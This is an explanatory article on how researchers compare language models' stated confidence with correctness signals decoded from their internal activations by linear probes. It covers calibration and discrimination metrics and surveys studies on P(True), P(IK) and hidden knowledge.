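# Internal Uncertainty Signals and Stated Confidence in Language Models

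## What a model computes, what it says, and why the difference matters

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A user who wonders how far to trust an answer can ask the model, which will write something like "I am 95% sure". Researchers who can run the model themselves can also record the numbers it computes while it answers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right. The two methods often disagree, and the probe is often more reliable.

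Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Sydney" and, when asked, states 95% confidence. A probe on the same computation estimates a 30% chance that the answer is right. The capital is Canberra, so the probe's estimate was more useful, but the user never saw it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, imagine a model telling a physician that it is 95% confident of a diagnosis it gets right only 40% of the time. They point out that ordinary users learn about a model's uncertainty mainly from its stated confidence.

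The practical question here is which figure people should trust. Something in the model's computation accompanied the error, and the epistemological question is whether the model had access to it in the way that a person has access to a reason for doubt. Both answers depend on what a probe is and what its success establishes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer takes the current vectors and adds something to them. One part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and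 colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. A twenty-token question produces 640 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, one for each token at each layer.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each word takes a great deal of computation, and the reader sees very little of it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) observe in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose even their token probabilities.

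### How a probe works

The term "linear classifier probe" dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To train a probe that predicts correctness, a researcher needs questions with known answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues follow the usual method. They put the questions to a model and label each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For each response, they take the activation vector from one layer at one token. They fit a linear classifier to the labelled vectors without changing the model, choose the best layer on a separate validation set, and test the classifier on new answers.

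The classifier is about as simple as classifiers get. If h is the activation vector, a typical probe computes

chance of being right = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, so 4,096 weights for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that best fit the labels. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it.

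Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the property itself from the activations, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised. They train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can fit only by memorising. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its score on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

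What a probe can assess also depends on which token it reads. At the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, a probe can only predict whether the model will get the question right. At the tokens of the answer itself ("Sydney"), it can assess that particular answer. The training and test data must also be kept separate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because examples built from the same source item appeared in both sets. Kirin now keeps all answers to a given question on the same side of the split.

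### Five ways to get a confidence figure

A probe is one of several sources of a confidence figure. Token probability takes the least computation. The version in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so "Sydney" written as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.72. But this is the probability of one particular wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a quiz question. A model has to divide its probability between them.

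Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question many times, say 20. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines confidence as the share of samples that match the answer, so if 12 of 20 samples give Sydney, the confidence is 60%. If the researcher groups answers by meaning, differences in wording don't affect the result. But 20 samples take roughly 20 times as much compute as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

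The remaining two methods ask the model whether its answer is correct. For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and its own proposed answer, offer "True" and "False" as options, and record the probability it gives to "True". For stated confidence, the researcher asks for a number or a phrase such as "almost certain" and uses the reply as the measure of confidence. This last method works on any chatbot because it needs only the model's text, while P(True) needs the token probabilities and a probe needs the activations.

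A probe must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which none of the other four methods strictly requires. A model asked for its confidence has had no comparable training unless its developers provided it. So when a probe outperforms stated confidence, part of its advantage may come from this training, and the comparison alone cannot show how much.

### Ranking answers and matching frequencies

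A single answer cannot show which figure is better, because even an answer with a true 30% chance of being right will be right three times in ten. Comparing the figures takes many answers and involves two properties. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration is agreement between the scores and the share of answers that are right.

| Answer | Right? | Stated confidence | Probe score |
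|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| C | no | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| D | yes | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| E | no | 0.95 | 0.2 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (some papers write AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. Stated confidence is tied on all six, so its AUROC is 0.5. The probe orders every pair correctly except D and C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

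The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. All five stated confidences fall into one bin. They average 0.95, but only 60% of the answers are right, so the gap is 35 percentage points. Five answers are too few to bin the probe's scores sensibly, but the scores average 0.64, which is close to the 0.60 share of right answers. Real gaps can be of a similar order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that forecasts a model stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

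Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. If the model had stated 60% for every answer, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) warn about this case in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* and compare it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. Conversely, halving all the probe's scores would not change its AUROC but would lower their average to 0.32, far below the true rate.

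Discrimination matters more than calibration when the question is what information a signal carries. Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can rescale badly calibrated scores, but rescaling can't separate answers that have the same score. A user who has to act on "95%" needs calibration as well.

### Four things a study can show

A probe with a high AUROC invites the comment that the model "knew" its answer was wrong. That comment runs together at least four claims about the internal signal:

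1. An outsider can decode it from the activations.
2. It is specific to this model.
3. The model's own behaviour depends on it.
4. The model can report it.

Different experiments test each claim. A probe that works on new questions shows that information can be decoded from the model. It doesn't show that the model uses that information because, as Belinkov stresses, the probe and the model are trained separately, and nothing in the procedure tests for use. A decoding claim must also specify what was decoded, since detecting an earlier mistake is different from predicting a wrong final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted false intermediate results in arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly but did little better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

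Testing whether a signal is specific to one model requires a second model for comparison. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give both models the same question and train a probe on each model's activations to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If the second model's activations predict this just as well, the signal probably reflects something about the question, such as its difficulty, and little that is specific to the first model. Because models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the comparison less clear, the team also tests the probes on only the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong. Privileged information is information about a model's own correctness that cannot be recovered from the question or from another model's activations.

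Whether a model's behaviour depends on the signal is a causal question, so researchers test it by changing the model's activations while it runs. They can add a chosen vector, which is called steering, delete the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction, or transplant activations from one run into another. If the answer or the stated confidence shifts in the predicted way, the model's behaviour depends on what they altered. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

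Reports are the most demanding case because a report can match the internal signal without drawing on it. A model might say "I am unsure" only because the question looks obscure, which any reader could notice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore require a task that nobody could solve from the input alone, and they argue that even success on such a task falls short of introspection in a strong sense. The experiments in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) apply a further criterion from the researcher Jack Lindsey, that the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a case in which probes recovered a signal that the models' verbal reports conveyed unreliably, so decoding a signal from a model does not guarantee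 that the model can report it.

If a model's report causally depends on the signal, so does its behaviour, because writing a report is a kind of behaviour. But other behaviour can depend on the signal even if the report does not. For example, a model could decline to answer more often when the signal is low and still state 95% whenever it does answer. A signal can also affect behaviour in a form too complex for a linear probe to decode. In the Sydney example, a 30% score from a well-tested probe supports the claim about decoding. Each of the other three claims would need a further experiment.

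Internalists about justification hold that a belief's justification depends only on factors internal to the believer, and a factor must be more than physically inside the believer to count as internal. A person's low iron level, for example, gives them no reason to believe anything until they see a blood test. Many internalists tie justification to what is available to the believer. Accessibilists require that the believer can reach the justifying factors by reflection or introspection, while mentalists require only that the factors be mental states. The information behind the 30% was inside the model as iron is inside the blood. Whether it also gave the model a reason to doubt "Sydney" depends on which of the four findings, if any, amounts to availability.

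## Asking models to judge their own answers

The most direct way to test whether a model can spot its own mistakes is to ask it whether its answers are right and score its replies. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2022 with four models that had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nearly all their tests used base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots.

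"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tests multiple-choice questions. Each option has a letter, so the model can answer with a single token, and the probability it gives that token, such as "(B)", serves as its confidence. On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test questions, the biggest models' probabilities matched how often they were right, and calibration improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

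P(True) is a harder test because the model has to assess an answer it wrote itself. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school word problems, story completion and short Python programs. Without worked examples in the prompt, most P(True) values were near 50%. With twenty examples, the largest model's values were reasonably calibrated, and the answers it scored above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they seem to have helped the model use the probability scale more than they helped it identify wrong answers.

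Models of every size judged the correctness of a small model's answers more accurately than that of a large model's. This makes sense because a capable model's mistakes tend to be plausible, especially to the model that made them. Models judged an answer better when they were first shown five of their own sampled answers to the same question. For example, a model asked whether James Monroe was the third US president does better if the prompt also lists its samples, two of which were "Thomas Jefferson". The benefit was smaller for long answers such as programs.

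### P(IK): predicting success before answering

The same team asked whether a model could predict its success before writing anything. P(IK), the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made without considering any particular answer. To get training data, the team sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's activations at the question's last token into one probability, and trained it together with the whole model on these labels.

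On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Transfer to other tasks was patchy, as the AUROC figures show:

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
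| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Neither training set included the word problems. Larger models transferred better, but the probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low. The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic problems very well but was poorly calibrated on them, with a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

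P(IK) also changed in response to material that the training had not covered. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

To check that the heads measured more than general difficulty, the team trained them on two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, then compared their scores on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. So the heads had picked up something specific to each model, but it raised the average P(IK) by only about six percentage points.

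P(IK) comes from a trained classifier, not from anything the model writes, so it is much closer to a probe than its name suggests. Unlike ordinary probe training, this training also altered the model itself and could reshape the activations to suit the prediction. Kadavath and colleagues considered having the model state its confidence in words, as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but set this aside because early experiments showed no major gains. Their P(IK) results are therefore evidence of what training can extract from a model, but little evidence of what confidence a model will state when simply asked.

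### Stated confidence after chatbot training

In an example adapted from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), a model answers 952 − 55 with "897" and gives its confidence as "61%". The model generates the "61%" as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in how it works forces that figure to match the probability it assigned to "897".

The further training that produces a chatbot affects both numbers. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people prefer. The reward pushes the model to put most of its probability on the preferred response, even when other answers are nearly as likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect in their own RLHF model, which looked badly overconfident, but flattening all its probabilities by one fixed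 amount largely corrected its calibration on three tests.

If RLHF distorts a model's token probabilities, its stated confidence might be better calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that it often was. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model on trivia, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. On trivia, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 for its answer probabilities and 0.068 for its stated confidence. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, usually improved calibration further. On the misconception questions, though, even GPT-4's stated confidence in a single guess had an error of 0.350.

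Two details limit this result. The companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question, in effect comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. Also, the advantage of stated confidence was mostly in calibration. On trivia, GPT-4's answers were ranked slightly better by sampled probabilities (an AUC of 0.950) than by stated confidence (0.937). Their AUC differs from AUROC in that it tracks accuracy as one keeps only the more confident answers.

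*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) later found the opposite when it compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. On school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% after tuning, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. This improved its calibration because the base model's stated confidence had been far too low. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, its stated confidence rose from 48% to 92% with accuracy at 68%, and calibration got worse. Instruction tuning raised stated confidence and worsened the calibration of token probabilities in all nine pairings of model and test. Even so, the tuned models' token probabilities were better calibrated than their stated confidence in eight pairings and equally well calibrated in the ninth.

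The two studies used different models and measured probability in different ways, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But chat models' stated confidence is clearly not always better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### Scores that barely vary

Stated confidence often hardly varies, so it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Confidence that is too high on average could still be useful if it were lower for wrong answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time and was right 57.2% of the time. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above guessing. A score based on the model's probabilities for the first token of its output reached 0.701 on the same questions.

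*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, the team compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Instruction-tuned models had an average expected calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models.

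For two more tasks with free-form answers, the team used semantic entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads across sampled answers with different meanings. Stated confidence followed this measure more closely on trivia than on questions about a passage, and more closely in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model writes "9" in many different internal states, a reader can't tell from the "9" which state it was in. The ratings can be useful when they do vary. The team had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times and chose between the answers by vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues also stress that token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so a low correlation between token probability and stated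 confidence doesn't show which of the two is inaccurate.

### How much depends on the wording

If a model had a settled estimate of its own reliability, different ways of asking for it should give similar results. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions to pass.

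Part of the explanation is that the stated confidence varied so little, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher. But the models' decisions to pass are hard to reconcile with those numbers. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model acting on a 90% estimate would therefore never pass, yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated 90% or more.

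The tone of a prompt also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, stated confidence rose and its relation to token probability weakened in all three cases. Telling the model to base its rating on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

Token probability has a similar weakness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness grade fixed, and recomputed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts, for five open models on four sets of questions. The average token probability ranged from 0.149 to 0.732 depending on the context. Changing the context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The AUROC ranking also reversed in 8 combinations.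 Any claim that one of these signals beats the other, including the conflicting results above, therefore needs to specify the exact prompts.

Kim and Kang also gave models ready-made trivia answers to rate. Replacing one correct form of an answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points, while replacing another model's wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only about 6. Confidence therefore depended more on how a correct answer was worded than on whether the answer was correct. On questions they had answered incorrectly, models stated about as much confidence in their own answer as in the correct one.

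### The newest models

Most of these detailed results come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger commercial models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been to a particular place could answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models, was last at 0.367.

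A model can be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the slightly older models in that study were overconfident, one by 29 points. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost every answer. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right.

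The largest gap between forecasts and results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and forecast its chances on each. These forecasts are P(IK) stated in words, without a trained head. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average forecast was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). Selection may explain some of the excess, because problems chosen for their high forecasts will tend to include those where the forecast was too high. The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714, and four of the nine successes were among the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more. However, nine successes is a small sample, and several shared a method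 of proof.

Not every model is overconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%, which made it slightly underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated an average confidence of 43%.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are better calibrated than comparable models that do not. More working does not reliably bring further improvement. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and got Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger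 reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

One possible reason is how these models are trained. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers and rewards correct ones, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to state low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Models also sometimes express doubt while reasoning through a problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 passages of this reasoning from 15 models. Training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often had no relation to whether the answer was right.

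### What a poor report leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers at 90% confidence or more, of which about 102 were right and 21 were wrong. There may have been nothing in the model's computation that distinguished the wrong answers from the right ones, so it had no basis for a better figure. Or there may have been a difference that had no effect on the figure it wrote. The written answers and confidence figures would be the same in both cases, so grading them can't show which explanation is correct. Asking again in different words may produce a better figure, but if it doesn't, both explanations remain possible.

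An accurate confidence report is also ambiguous, because the model may have noticed only that the question is obscure. Token probabilities narrow the possible explanations a little. Gemma's token probabilities ranked its answers better than its stated confidence did, so its output contained at least some information that its reports left out. Finding out how much more information there is requires examining the model's activations.

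## Probes that find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one

Two early studies compared models' answers with answers read from their activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, paired each yes–no question with both answers and searched for a direction in the activations along which exactly one of the two scored as true. The method needed no labelled answers and got 71.2% of questions right on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that trained probes were more accurate than the outputs of two older models, largely because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers. On two of their three question sets, the probe and the output rarely gave opposite answers when both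 had high confidence.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) objects that research of this kind mostly used statements researchers had constructed rather than claims the models had generated. Two later studies, by overlapping teams at the Technion and Google, avoid most of this problem by testing probes on answers the models wrote. Orgad and colleagues measured how well a probe detects errors. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often a probe scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, and whether the model's output probabilities do this as well.

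### The signal peaks at the answer itself

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten sets of questions, which covered trivia, film casts, maths word problems, film reviews and several kinds of common-sense reasoning. The models answered in ordinary sentences of any length, so the researchers had to decide which token to read. Earlier studies had usually read the last token of the question or of the response.

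The team tried probing the exact answer tokens, the part of a response that determines whether it is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". To find these tokens, a program searched the response for the reference answer, and if that failed, Mistral-7B-Instruct extracted the phrase.

How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token they read. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. Nearly all the models and question sets showed this pattern, and probes usually worked best on middle or later layers.

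When applied to the whole response, P(True) reached 0.66 on the same answers and the mean logit reached 0.60. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability. On the exact answer alone, P(True) rose to 0.74 and the lowest logit among the answer tokens reached 0.75. Much of the probe's apparent lead therefore came from targeting the exact answer, though a gap of about 0.10 remained.

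That gap varied with the model and the task. The table compares the probe to one of the better scores available from the output, the lowest token probability in the exact answer.

| Model | Trivia: lowest probability | Trivia: probe | Maths: lowest probability | Maths: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
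| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

On trivia, the probe did no better than token probabilities for the base models, but it did better for the instruction-tuned ones. In Mistral's case, this was because the token probabilities became less informative after tuning, while the probe's score barely changed. The base and tuned versions of a model write different answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but the result fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning worsens the calibration of token probabilities. On maths, the probe did better than token probabilities in all four models.

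For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap was much wider on several common-sense tasks. One was Winobias, where a model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. The probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.57 for the lowest token probability and 0.45 for P(True), slightly worse than guessing.

### Probes that work for one skill only

These figures come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question, usually with 10,000 marked training answers. Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on the other nine sets. They counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for a signal that reverses direction between tasks. Most of the scores were above 0.5, which might suggest a general signal of truth that any probe would find.

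The team then subtracted the score obtained by using the lowest logit in the answer on the same questions, and most of the advantage disappeared. A probe trained on another task rarely did better than this simple measure, which needs no training. The exceptions were mainly between tasks that use similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets that test factual recall, and among three that test common-sense reasoning. They also transferred somewhat from trivia to maths, but less well in reverse, and the team could not explain this.

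Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models encode several distinct notions of truth. A more cautious interpretation is that each probe detects whatever activation patterns correlate with correctness on its own task. Either way, a user cannot judge from an AUC of 0.85 on trivia how far to trust the same probe on a legal question.

### Choosing among thirty answers

A probe can detect that an answer is wrong without identifying the right one. To test whether probes can also identify the right answer, the team sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than 20 different answers and named the correct author, Frederick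 Forsyth, once.

Probes could partly predict these patterns from the activations of a single answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the AUC was 0.84 for questions that drew many different answers, 0.82 for those the model mostly got right, and only 0.67 for those on which it kept repeating one mistake. Across the four models, the AUC for repeated mistakes ranged from 0.59 to 0.67. Checking agreement among samples also misses these mistakes, so a method that caught them reliably would be especially useful.

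The researchers next picked the sampled answer with the highest probe score and compared this method with three others: greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step; picking a sample at random; and picking the most frequent sampled answer. The table gives the share of trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct answered correctly with each method.

| Type of question | Greedy | Random | Most frequent | Highest probe score |
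|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mostly right, with some errors | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, right at least once | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Many answers, right at least once | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The third row is the most striking. On questions where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer, the probe picked a right answer 53% of the time. For example, it selected "Blaenavon" over the 29 instances of "Caerleon". Choosing the most frequent answer scores zero because this row includes only questions where that answer is wrong, so random choice is a fairer comparison. The probe did more than three times as well as random choice.

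Sorting questions into these rows requires knowing the correct answers. Across all questions, choosing by probe was eight percentage points more accurate than greedy decoding and four points more accurate than choosing the most frequent answer. The overall gain was limited because the probe reduced accuracy on questions the model mostly got right. Some models and tasks showed no gain. On trivia, base Mistral-7B scored 62% with the probe, 63% with greedy decoding and 65% with the most frequent answer. On maths, choosing by probe instead of by frequency raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 57% to 70%, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 91% with either method.

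In some cases, the activations distinguished a right answer from a wrong one that the model preferred. The experiment was not designed to measure how common such cases are, and it could not detect cases where the right answer was missing from the 30 samples.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a high AUC across many questions may reflect a model's uncertainty more than its knowledge of the facts. Suppose a probe gave 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. It would have a good AUC because most right answers are to easy questions, but it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Ashuach and colleagues cite research that attributes much of probes' reported accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions.

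Their measure, K, therefore compares only answers to the same question. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, a′)]

Here Ω is the set of all pairs of one right answer a and one plausible wrong answer a′, and |Ω| is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so K is the share of pairs that the scores put in the correct order. Ties count as failures, so the probe that gives every answer to a question the same score has a K of zero.

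An invented set of scores for the question about Australia's capital shows how this works:

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Perth | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The output probabilities order four of them correctly and fail on the two that involve Sydney, so K is 4/6, or 0.67. The probe orders all six correctly, so its K is 1.0.

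Gekhman and colleagues call a score internal if it uses activations and external if it uses only the model's output probabilities. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

Under this definition, a single good probe is enough for the internal side, but the external side covers every score that anyone could compute from the output probabilities. The study tested three of these scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). The gap would shrink with a better external score and widen with a better probe.

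Chatbots do not normally show users P(True) or the other two "external" scores. The team also tried asking the models to state a score, on scales such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 100, but dropped the method after poor results in early experiments. The study therefore measures the gap between a probe and the output probabilities, not between a probe and stated confidence. The gap for stated confidence may be larger, since stated scores did worse than P(True) in those early trials, but the study gives no figure for it.

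### What the measurement found

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The team chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each of about 1,700 test questions, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples from each of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A fourth model graded the answers, and a manual check of 1,080 of its grades implied an accuracy above 99%. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

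The probe's training data came from 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each question supplied one right answer and one wrong answer sampled from the same model. This was meant to teach the probe to tell apart two answers to the same question. If the wrong answers had come from questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to recognise those questions instead.

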